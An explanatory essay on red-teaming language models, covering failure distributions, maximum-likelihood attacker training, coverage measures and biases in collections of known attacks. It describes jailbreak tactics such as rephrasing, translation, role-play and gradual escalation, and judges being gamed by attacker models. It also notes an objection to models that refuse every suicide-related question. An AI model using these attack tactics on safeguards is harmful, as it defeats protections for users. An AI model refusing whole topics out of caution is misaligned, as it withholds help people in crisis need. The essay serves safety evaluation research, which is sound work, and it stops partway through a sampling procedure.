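# Why red-teaming from known failures misses unknown failures in language models

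## What is red-teaming, and what does it mean to cover a model's failures?

Red-teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using the term by the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and the term later spread to computer security. For a language model (a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives), red-teaming means searching for prompts, the texts people type in, that make the model produce something it should not, such as an insult, a stranger's phone number or instructions for a weapon. Feffer and colleagues found little agreement on anything more specific. In the six exercises they examined, some testers looked for national-security risks and others for "harmful" behaviour in general. The testers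 could be hand-picked experts, crowds of recruits or other language models.

People first did red-teaming by hand. Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind automated the search in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They used one language model to write half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier to detect offensive replies. The classifier flagged the replies to 18,444 questions (3.7%) as offensive. The human-written collection they used for comparison had 2,598 opening questions in total. They were motivated partly by the failure of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after users provoked it into posting racist tweets. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Perez and colleagues hoped their method would reduce the number of such oversights, but wrote that it would not find all of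 them.

Red-teaming has since grown much larger in scale. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an automated agent that ran 674 attacks on one of Meta's models in about three hours, although a full assessment would still take days. OpenAI has trained an attacker called GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that type (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). But we can't tell from the number of attacks alone how much of a model's misbehaviour the search has reached, because we would also need to know how much there is to find.

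### An example: invented refund rules

In November 2022, a customer named Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a traveller could fly first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. The airline lost the resulting case in the Civil Resolution Tribunal, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), and had to pay $812.02. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model, but the mistake is still a good, harmless example of a failure.

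Suppose an airline wants to catch such mistakes in a language model before its customers do. The model under test is the *target model*. A second language model, the *attacker model*, plays the customers and writes prompts that might get the target to state a false rule. A *judge*, which can be a person, another model, or a few lines of code, then decides whether each response counts as a failure.

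Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM ran a similar test in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025). Their simulated customers tried to get cancellations and refunds that were against company policy. The judge was a list of forbidden actions, and an attack succeeded only if the target carried one out, for instance by cancelling a non-cancellable ticket. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful.

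### What counts as a failure

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer once and an invented rule the next time. Each prompt $x$ therefore has a failure rate. We measure it with $r(x)$, the average score that the judge gives to the target's possible responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge only answers yes or no, $r(x)$ is the probability of a failure. A *failure prompt* is a prompt whose $r(x)$ reaches a stated threshold, such as 0.5. The same average often serves as the *reward*, the score that an attacker model is trained to raise. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) defines the reward this way.

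The threshold is a choice, and so is nearly everything else that determines $r(x)$, including the judge. Perez and colleagues ran two judges over the same half-million replies. A classifier for offensive language marked 18,444 of them, and a program that looked for thirteen consecutive words copied from the training data marked 1,709.

Judges also make mistakes. In a human audit for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), automated judges did no better on average than a coin flip on the unusual responses that attacks produce. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the failure criterion that people care about from the judge that stands in for it. In one example, two models both truly fail half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each. The measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly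 false alarms on the first model and mostly misses on the second.

Whether a test finds a failure also depends on the number of tries. If a prompt fails with probability $p$ on one try, the chance of at least one failure in $K$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that, in a published attack that sampled 392 responses per prompt, a prompt that fails one time in a hundred would fail at least once with probability 0.98. In Nakash and colleagues' airline test with GPT-4o, a simulated customer with no particular strategy succeeded in 42.5% of cases with one try, 53.3% with two and 57.5% with three. If every scenario had carried the same 42.5% risk, the success rate after three tries would have been 81%. The actual rise was much smaller, so the scenarios must have differed a lot, with some failing almost every time and others hardly ever.

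Sampling settings also affect whether red-teaming finds a failure. One such setting, temperature, controls how random the model's word choices are. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 chat models under dozens of settings. The failure rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the rate of at least one failure in 49 tries rose with temperature, because many prompts that had almost never caused failures now did occasionally.

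Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that a harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling. The phrase "all the prompts on which this model fails" has a definite meaning only after someone has specified these.

### The failure distribution

Even then, a bare list of failure prompts would be of little use. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about $10^{94}$ different prompts of twenty pieces each, and nearly all of them are gibberish that no customer would type. So researchers weight the prompts. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, use a distribution of this form:

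$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the *failure distribution*. The first factor, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$, is the prior probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt $x$. It keeps the weight on natural text. The second factor raises the weight of prompts that fail often, and $\beta$ sets how sharply. At $\beta=1$, a prompt that fails nine times in ten gets 2.2 times the weight of an equally natural prompt that fails one time in ten. At $\beta=0.1$, it gets nearly 3,000 times the weight. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to"; dividing the weights by $Z$, their sum over every possible prompt, turns them into probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the prior as the starting point and the exponential as the evidence.

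Since $\exp(0)=1$, a harmless prompt with $r=0$ keeps its prior weight, so when failures are rare, $\beta$ has to be small for most of $p^*$ to fall on them. Suppose failure prompts, all with $r=1$, make up a millionth of the prior, and every other prompt has $r=0$. At $\beta=0.1$, only about 2% of $p^*$ falls on the failures. At $\beta=0.05$, 99.8% does.

Making $\beta$ small has a drawback, though. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a close variant of the formula in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, and they expect that a much smaller $\beta$ would pull the attacker towards odd prompts that merely exploit quirks of the judge. So there is a family of failure distributions, one for each choice of prior, judge and $\beta$.

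Nobody can write any of them down for a real model. Testers can only estimate $r(x)$ from a handful of responses, and only for prompts they have tried. They can estimate the ratio of two tried prompts' weights, because $Z$ cancels. But they can't work out what share of the total weight the tried prompts hold, because $Z$ also sums over all the untried ones. Most of the difficulty with unknown failures comes from not knowing $Z$.

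The failures that customers actually meet follow a different distribution from $p^*$. It depends on the *deployment distribution* $d(x)$, the prompts that the target receives in real use, including misuse. With a yes-or-no judge, these failures follow $d(x)\,r(x)$, again up to a constant. If someone posts a working trick on a forum and thousands of people paste it in the next day, $d(x)$ jumps for that prompt, while $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $p^*(x)$ stay the same. If customers send two prompts equally often, and one fails nine times in ten and the other once in ten, the first causes nine times as many real failures, but its exponential factor in $p^*$ is 3,000 times as large. Perez and colleagues also warn that a failure that turns up only a few times among generated questions may be more common in deployment.

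### KL divergence and maximum likelihood

To measure how far an attacker model is from $p^*$, researchers use *KL divergence*. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

$D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average, over prompts drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each prompt is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Swapping the distributions can change the result. Suppose that failures come in two kinds, each with half of the probability in $p^*$, and that an attacker $q$ writes only the first kind, in the same relative proportions as $p^*$. Then $D(q\,\|\,p^*)$ is one bit, because every prompt the attacker writes is a real failure that is twice as probable under $q$ as under $p^*$. But $D(p^*\,\|\,q)$ is infinite, because the attacker never writes the second kind.

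The formula for $p^*$ also comes from a KL divergence. Yun and colleagues start from an attacker that maximizes the judge's average score minus a penalty of $\beta$ times $D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$, and $p^*$ is the exact solution to that problem. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the attacker is penalized for straying from natural text.

*Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning, is the usual way to teach a model to imitate. It adjusts the model to make the examples in a dataset as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising $D(\text{data}\,\|\,q)$. The model is therefore fitted to the data rather than to $p^*$. If nine out of ten collected failures are bereavement stories, an attacker that fits the collection perfectly will write bereavement stories nine times out of ten, whatever their share of $p^*$.

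### Three meanings of coverage

Failure prompts tend to cluster into *modes*, groups of prompts that work for the same reason. For example, the airline's model could have four modes. Bereavement stories make up 90% of the failure distribution, questions that mix up two fare types 6%, questions in a language the policy was never translated into 3%, and messages from people posing as staff 1%. Only the staff messages lead to unlimited refunds. We can use this example to compare three red-teaming methods.

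| Method finds | Share of probability | Modes found | Finds the worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement stories | 90% | 1 of 4 | no |
| Mixed fares, untranslated language | 9% | 2 of 4 | no |
| People posing as staff | 1% | 1 of 4 | yes |

Each method leads in only one column. All three columns are reasonable interpretations of *coverage*, so a claim that a method "improves coverage" means little unless we know which one it refers to. Perez and colleagues want diverse prompts in order to "maximize test coverage", but don't define the term.

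The count of modes is the least well defined of the three, because it depends on how one draws the clusters. Perez and colleagues got 100 clusters from their 18,444 failures because they asked for 100. Calculating the share of probability requires $Z$, which is unknown. A tester can identify the worst failure found so far, but can't rule out a worse one.

### What people do with known failures

The failures that people or machines have already collected are the *known failures*, and red-teamers put them to four uses.

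An attacker model can imitate known failures. Perez and colleagues put five at a time into the attacker's prompt, favouring those with high scores. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the attacker on known failures by maximum likelihood.

A search can also start from known failures and then change them, or the attacker, in whatever way raises the judge's score. Perez and colleagues took the fine-tuned imitator and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using the judge's score as the reward. In the run with the lightest penalty for straying from the imitator, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had converged on a single successful pattern, which researchers call *mode collapse*.

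A fixed collection of prompts is convenient for testing because a developer can run it against every new version of a model and count the failures. AdvBench, whose 520 prompts Kaur uses as a running example, is one such collection.

Finally, researchers train the target itself on known failures. In Yun and colleagues' *safety fine-tuning*, the target writes a refusal to each collected attack and is then trained on the pairs. Lee and colleagues use one collection of attacks first to retrain the attacker and then to train the target to refuse. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues use GPT-Red's attacks both to train and to evaluate the company's models. They say they built GPT-Red because existing attack datasets are too small, so models quickly learn to resist the patterns in the data but stay vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

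## What do collections of known failures leave out?

A prompt enters a collection of known failures only if somebody tries it and a judge marks the response as a failure. If $c(x)$ is the chance that the collectors try prompt $x$, the collection follows $c(x)\,r(x)$, up to a constant, while the failures that customers meet follow $d(x)\,r(x)$. Because $c(x)$ depends on who the collectors are, what occurs to them and what they earn for it, there is no reason to expect it to match either $d(x)$ or the prior $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$. Collecting more prompts in the same way doesn't fix this, because prompts for which $c(x)$ is zero will never enter the collection.

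### The people who write the prompts

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) gathered 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They hired 324 people in the United States, 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns, and tried to make it behave badly. The instructions listed a few example topics and asked for one topic per conversation, but otherwise left the method to the worker. At every turn the assistant gave two responses and the worker picked the more harmful one. Afterwards the workers scored their own success from 0 to 4. They reported success only about 35% of the time, so most entries are attempts rather than model failures.

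Ganguli and colleagues got roughly 80% of their attacks from about 50 of their workers. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25 and only two were 65 or older. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population. A different group would probably have found different failures, but the team couldn't check because the survey was anonymous.

The choice of target models also shaped the collection. The twelve models came in three sizes, with four versions of each size, one with no safety measure and three with different safety measures. One of the twelve received 17,739 of the attacks (46%), because Anthropic needed that many responses from a single model to train another model to score harmlessness.

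Reviewers tagged the topics of 1,000 of these conversations. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Of these, attacks about non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Self-harm, terrorism, and child abuse came up less often. Reviewers also often used the tag "Other", although they had twenty tags to choose from.

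Language can narrow a collection in the same way. In the airline example, a team that tests only in English will miss failures in languages the policy was never translated into. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, propose measuring attacks separately for each of the 112 combinations of 14 harm categories and the eight languages Meta's Llama models support. Their main experiments use English prompts, so they cover 14 of these combinations.

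### Near-copies

Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so they earned more per hour by working faster. Some wrote a template for requesting insults and then changed a word or two each time. Such prompts add many entries to a collection but reveal few new reasons for failure.

Kaur borrows a correction for this from survey statistics. Suppose that a collection of $n$ prompts consists of families with an average size of $m$, and that the results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$. The collection then carries about as much information as this number of independent prompts:

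$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With families of $m = 25$ prompts and a correlation of only $\rho = 0.1$, the denominator is 3.4, so a collection the size of AdvBench (520 prompts) is equivalent to about 153 independent prompts. If the correlation were perfect, it would be equivalent to about 21, one for each family. These values of $m$ and $\rho$ are illustrative and were not measured on AdvBench.

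Removing near-copies requires deciding what counts as a copy. Hu and colleagues compare the pairs of neighbouring words in two prompts and reject the new prompt if the similarity reaches one third, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. This catches reused templates but misses differently worded prompts that work for the same reason, so they also count topics.

### Techniques that nobody tried

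Ganguli and colleagues knew of two gaps in their collection of nearly 39,000 attempted attacks by paid participants. It contained no attacks that involved writing code, although the models had trained partly on code. It also lacked attacks in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character. A few Anthropic staff found that these worked when they tested the models informally.

Code attacks may be missing partly because the instructions didn't mention code. Ganguli and colleagues had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity, and they suggest that domain experts might have tried such attacks without being told to. But people given a detailed list of things to try may stick to the list.

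Some omissions are deliberate. Kaur's review of eight test suites includes the Chinese subset of SafetyBench, which has 2,100 multiple-choice questions. Its makers removed questions with highly sensitive keywords because the filters on commercial models would have interfered with the test.

A collection can also include a relevant request but in too few wordings. Published attacks have got past refusals by rewriting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or framing it as role-play. Kaur therefore distinguishes between "behavioral safety", where a model refuses particular formulations, and "structural safety", where it avoids the harm however the user phrases the request. A list with one wording per request tests only behavioral safety.

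Testers can't try every wording of an attack, even when they already know the harmful queries and the tactics for disguising them. WildJailbreak, a public collection of attack prompts, contains roughly 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 such tactics. Choosing one query and two tactics in order gives more than 8 trillion possible combinations. Trying them all at one per second would take over 250,000 years, and ten thousand trials would cover at most about one in 800 million of them.

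That fraction may understate coverage. Many of the tactics must resemble each other, so the 8 trillion combinations may contain far fewer modes, and a well-chosen ten thousand might reach a good share of them. But the 8 trillion includes only tactics that somebody has already thought of.

### How far test prompts are from ordinary use

Kaur compared two widely used collections, AdvBench and the 400-prompt HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public record of conversations with chatbots. She measured similarity first by the distinctive words that two texts share, then with a neural network that compares their meaning.

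| Measure | Similarity within the test collections | Similarity between test prompts and real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Meaning | 0.19 | 0.055 |

The test prompts resemble each other more than three times as much as they resemble real queries. This gap is less striking than it sounds, because nearly any collection on one subject would have one. Two recipes, for example, resemble each other more than either resembles a random message to a chatbot.

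AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as they are from real queries. Kaur's distances are 0.014 to 0.022 between the two collections, and 0.014 to 0.020 between the collections and the real queries. Two good samples of the same population of harmful requests should be close together, so either at least one collection is a poor sample or the two were meant to sample different populations.

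Kaur notes that the LMSYS queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how far the test prompts are from real attacks. A collection of attacks could be far from ordinary use but close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Measuring the distance from real attacks would require a large corpus of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of no public one. She thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing collections.

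### Conversations and tools

AdvBench and HarmBench list single requests, while real users can reply to what the model says. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends testing longer conversations, because people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually. A model that handles the first message well may provide harmful information by the fifth.

Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic in which a user seeks help with a romance scam over several messages, claiming to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each message would fit in a collection of harmless prompts, and the user's intent to exploit vulnerable people becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

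Collecting whole conversations solves only part of the problem, because each user message depends on the target model's previous answer. A script that worked on one model stops making sense when another model answers differently. Anthropic instead has a second model play the user and respond to the target's answers, so repeated tests can produce different conversations. The target fails if any of its responses is inappropriate.

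Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) shows that single prompts miss failures that appear over several turns. Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Depending on the model, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns.

Some of this rise is expected, since a longer conversation gives the attacker more tries. But if each model failed at a fixed rate per message, more messages would not change the ranking of the models, and Cisco found that the ranking did change. A developer who uses single prompts to pick the safest model could therefore pick the wrong one for a conversational product. Cisco also found that the single-prompt failures were concentrated in a few techniques and topics, so collecting more of them may mostly turn up more of the same kinds.

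Collections that store only prompts and written replies also leave out failures in how a model uses tools. A model that can issue refunds may write a polite reply while cancelling a ticket it should have left alone. For this reason, the judge in the IBM airline test by Nakash and colleagues looked at the target's actions.

Testing models with tools also carries risks. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after incidents in its own tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This was probably sensible, but those evaluations can't add failures to the collection while they are paused.

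### Failures the judge cannot recognise

Even when someone tries the right prompt, the failure is missed if the judge doesn't recognise it. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) had this problem in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* when they tried to make GPT-3 produce false statements. They first trained a judge on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labelled "true" or "false". Then they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, rewarding it whenever the judge labelled GPT-3's text false.

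The judge marked 95% of the text resulting from the attack as false, but the text showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Much of it was toxic and described violent events without making any claim that could be true or false. CREAK has no label for such text, so the judge had to label it true or false, and the attacker exploited this.

Casper and colleagues' alternative was to look at the target's output before deciding exactly what a failure was:

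1. They sampled a large amount of text from GPT-3, grouped similar sentences together and drew evenly from the groups to get a varied set.
2. They paid people to label 20,000 of these statements. On seeing the data, they realised that many were opinions, vague or too obscure to judge, so they added a third label, "neither". They also narrowed the failure they were looking for to statements that are false by common knowledge.
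3. They trained a new judge on these labels and used it to reward a new attacker.

Two people labelled each statement, and 18% of the statements were labelled "neither". With the new judge, the attacker moved towards American politics and produced text on subjects that often attract misinformation. The judge classified 74% of that text as false, compared with 30% of GPT-3's ordinary output. Hardly any of the training statements labelled false were about politics, so the search had gone beyond its examples. A judge trained on ChatGPT's labels instead of the human ones was about as easy to fool as the one trained on CREAK.

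The experiment's positive result is weaker than its negative one. The 74% figure comes from the new judge, which recognised only 44% of the false statements and 19% of the "neither" statements in a validation set. Several of the example responses in the paper are too garbled to be clearly true or false. Casper and colleagues also knew from the start that they were looking for falsehoods. They leave for future work the case where testers have no prior idea of the failure.

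Human judges also miss failures. Ganguli and colleagues had four people rate the same attacks, and their agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.55 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Some crowdworkers asked the models for instructions on making weapons or drugs, and it's unclear whether they knew enough chemistry to tell a working answer from nonsense.

A judge can also use the wrong criterion for success. Many safety tests count refusals. Ryan reports Anthropic's objection that a model could refuse every question about suicide, score well, and fail to direct a person in crisis to help. If the judge treats every refusal as safe, these failures will never enter a collection. According to Business Standard, an AI judge may also pass harmful information because the response includes a warning.

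### Failures that have gone out of date

Known failures are specific to the model they were found on. Nearly half of Ganguli and colleagues' attacks targeted a 2022 model whose only safety measure was a set of example conversations showing good behaviour. Those attacks are of little use for predicting which prompts work on a current model.

Hu and colleagues report that one existing attack method had a success rate of 100% against Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but 0% against a hardened version of the same model. Someone who tested the hardened version with that method alone would have concluded that it was safe, but Hu and colleagues' own method succeeded against it 83% of the time.

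In one study, a Llama model went through two rounds of safety fine-tuning on attacks from earlier rounds. The average success rate of an attacker that never adapted fell from 21.1% to 13.7%, a relative drop of about a third. The rate for a second attacker, which trained on fresh failures after each round, fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, or about a fifth. A test that keeps the old attacks will therefore tend to overstate the improvement.

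The problem gets worse if the test prompts end up in the target model's training data. Hu and colleagues warn that a better refusal rate on a fixed list may then reflect memorisation instead of safety.

### Testing against written policies

Hu and colleagues propose starting from written policies instead of a list of examples. They use the 14 categories of unsafe content defined for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, including violent crimes, privacy and election misinformation. The attacker model reads the definition of one category and writes thousands of prompts that might make the target violate that policy. The target answers each prompt five times, and a prompt counts as successful only if Llama Guard judges all five answers unsafe.

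This rule selects prompts that fail very reliably. A prompt that fails 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of being included, and one that fails half the time has a 3% chance. The rule therefore excludes many prompts that would cause trouble in real use.

Hu and colleagues then score the attacker on three measures. Their *coverage* is the share of categories in which more than 10% of the attacker's prompts are successful and not near-copies:

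$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{ASR}_{p,l}>0.1\right]$$

Here $P$ is the number of policies, $L$ the number of languages and $\text{ASR}_{p,l}$ the attack success rate for one policy in one language. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result differs from both the share of the failure distribution and the number of modes, because a category counts as covered even if all its successful prompts exploit the same weakness.

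*Diversity* is the average number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts in a category. *Fidelity* is the perplexity of real prompts divided by that of the attacker's prompts. Perplexity is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict, so a fidelity score near 1 means that the attacker's prompts are about as predictable as real ones. Hu and colleagues measured perplexity with a small model they trained on prompts that users had typed into a chatbot. Those prompts were all in English, so the score doesn't apply to other languages.

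The results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 show how the measures pull against each other:

| Attacker model | Coverage | Average attack success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| No training, told to avoid a topic already used | 57% | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| No training, steered towards users' wording | 57% | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
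| Trained on successful attacks | 93% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Same, with similar attacks removed | 86% | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successful attacks and natural wording | 86% | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained with similar attacks removed and on natural wording | 86% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

The attacker with the highest success rate has one of the lowest diversity scores and the lowest fidelity. The attacker in the last row beats the untrained one on every measure but isn't the best on any. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing an attacker for its coverage when discovering risks, for its diversity when doing safety fine-tuning, and for its fidelity when estimating how often real users will meet a failure.

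The untrained attacker passed the 10% mark in nine of the 14 categories. After training on successful attacks from only those nine, it also passed the mark in four of the other five. The target hadn't changed, so the earlier low results in those four categories reflected a weak attacker rather than a safe target. With more than 3,000 training examples per category, the attacker began to overfit and did worse on categories it hadn't been trained on.

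With policies, a tester can add a new category by writing a paragraph instead of collecting hundreds of examples, but somebody still has to write the list. A chatbot that invents a refund rule doesn't fit well into any of Llama Guard's 14 categories, so this search would not have targeted the mistake that lost Air Canada its case. The airline would first have had to think of the problem and write a policy about refund rules.

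## Why can the failure distribution not be learned directly by maximum likelihood?

An attacker that sampled prompts from the failure distribution $p^*$ would reach every mode, including those that no collector had tried and no policy author had thought of. Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning trains an attacker to match the distribution its examples come from. Known failures don't come from $p^*$, so fine-tuning on them doesn't teach the attacker to sample from it.

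### What maximum likelihood needs

Write $p_\theta(x)$ for the probability that the attacker produces the prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the attacker's adjustable parameters. If we want the attacker to match $p^*$, maximum likelihood means choosing $\theta$ to make this average as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)]=\sum_x p^*(x)\log p_\theta(x)$$

The same sum appears when we write out the KL divergence:

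$$D(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_x p^*(x)\log p^*(x)-\sum_x p^*(x)\log p_\theta(x)$$

The first sum on the right doesn't contain $\theta$, so training can't change it. Raising the average log-probability is therefore the same as lowering the divergence, which reaches zero when the attacker equals $p^*$.

Nobody can add up a sum over every possible prompt. In practice, training uses $n$ examples and maximises their average log-probability:

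$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i)$$

If the examples are random draws from $p^*$, this average approaches the one we want as $n$ grows. If they come from another distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$, it approaches the average under $p_{\text{data}}$ instead, and the best attacker by that measure is a copy of $p_{\text{data}}$. For a collection of known failures, $p_{\text{data}}$ depends on what the collectors happened to try.

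Testers can estimate the weight under $p^*$ of any prompt they have thought of by sending it to the target a few times. But maximum likelihood needs draws from $p^*$ rather than scores, and drawing a prompt from $p^*$ is much harder than scoring one.

### An example with four modes

This example uses the airline's four kinds of failure again, with new numbers. Bereavement stories make up half of $p^*$ but 90% of the known failures. The collectors found some questions that mix up two fare types, but they never tried an untranslated language or posed as staff.

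| Mode | Share of $p^*$ | Share of known failures | Share of the fitted attacker's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement stories | 50% | 90% | about 90% |
| Mixed fares | 30% | 10% | about 10% |
| Untranslated language | 15% | 0% | one in a million |
| People posing as staff | 5% | 0% | one in a million |

The last column has no zeros because, as *Stable-GFlowNet* points out, a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. One in a million is an assumption. Suppose also that the attacker gets the proportions within each mode right. Then the divergence is

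$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1}+0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{10^{-6}}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{10^{-6}}\approx 2.36$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural; 2.36 nats are about 3.4 bits. The two missing modes account for 2.33 of the 2.36 nats, although they hold only a fifth of the probability in $p^*$. The surplus of bereavement stories contributes very little.

A tester needs far more prompts to find the missing modes with the fitted attacker. An attacker that matched $p^*$ would generate a message from a supposed staff member once in 20 prompts on average, while the fitted attacker generates one in a million. If the tester stops after 10,000 prompts, there is a 99% chance that none of them is a staff message.

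Collecting more failures in the same way can make this worse. A simple model could estimate each mode's share by counting, after adding one imaginary example of each mode so that no share is zero. After 1,000 known failures, it gives each missing mode a share of 1 in 1,004, and the divergence is 0.98 nats. After a million, each missing mode's share is about one in a million, and the divergence is 2.36 nats. Language models don't count like this, but maximum likelihood also pushes them to give missing modes less probability, because any probability they give to a mode outside the data could have gone to the examples.

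### Reweighting the examples

Statisticians have a standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution, which is to give each example a weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

In the airline example, every bereavement story would get a weight of 5/9 and every mixed-fare question a weight of 3. The fitted attacker would then write 62.5% bereavement stories and 37.5% mixed-fare questions, which is the correct ratio. But the equation holds only if $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is above zero wherever $p^*(x)$ is, and the collection contains no staff messages to weight. If staff messages and untranslated questions each stay at a probability of one in a million, the divergence falls only from 2.36 to 2.15 nats.

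Reweighting is also fragile where it does apply. If only one of 10,000 known failures is a staff message, its weight is 500, and an attacker trained with that weight will probably learn that message rather than the mode. Computing the weights also requires $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, the probability that the collectors would come up with a given prompt, which nobody knows when people wrote the prompts.

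### What maximum likelihood does guarantee

None of this makes maximum likelihood a bad method. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove that it is rather good at covering the distribution its examples come from. They work with a quantity they call the *coverage profile*. For an attacker, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(p\,\|\,p_\theta)=\Pr_{x\sim p}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\ge N\right]$$

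This is the share of $p$ that falls on prompts whose probability under the attacker is at most $1/N$ of their probability under $p$. Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage. A tester can compensate for a small underestimate by drawing more prompts, but not for a huge one.

The airline's fitted attacker has an almost perfect profile relative to the known failures, because it assigns none of them a probability that is noticeably too low. Relative to $p^*$, however, the probability it assigns to 20% of failures is too low by a factor of at least 50,000.

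Chen and colleagues also prove that a low divergence rules out a bad profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(p\,\|\,p_\theta)\le\frac{D(p\,\|\,p_\theta)}{\ln(N/e)}$$

With 2.36 nats and $N=50{,}000$, the limit is 24%, not far above the actual 20%. But a small profile doesn't guarantee a small divergence. If a model trains on $n$ examples, an outcome with probability below $1/n$ may well not appear in them. A model that matches the observed frequencies then gives that outcome a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. The profile is still tiny because the model misses so little of the probability. Chen and colleagues extend this to much richer models. Roughly, after enough examples, whatever the model badly underrates is almost certainly rare in the distribution the examples came from.

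If we could draw 3,003 prompts from $p^*$ itself, we would have a 95% chance of sampling at least one prompt from a mode that makes up only 0.1% of $p^*$. But known failures come from a different source, which can lack a mode that is common in $p^*$. Chen and colleagues see "little hope" of covering a task that the training data don't reasonably cover.

"Reasonably" leaves some room, because the data don't have to match $p^*$ exactly. If staff messages made up 1% of the known failures instead of their true 5%, a model that faithfully reproduced the data would write one in about every hundred prompts, and the tester would soon find the mode. An underrepresented mode takes proportionally more draws to find, which is a smaller problem than a mode missing from the data.

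The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the source of the examples exactly, which is doubtful for a small attacker. Chen and colleagues mainly consider pretraining, though they say their setting also describes supervised fine-tuning, with some caveats. A falling loss doesn't prove that coverage is improving. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse.

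### What "infeasible" means

There is a simple way to get real samples from $p^*$:

1. Let an ordinary language model write a prompt $x$, which is a draw from the prior $p_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Send the prompt to the target and have the judge score the responses to estimate $r(x)$.
3. Keep the prompt with probability $\exp((r(x)-1)/\beta)$ and otherwise throw it away.

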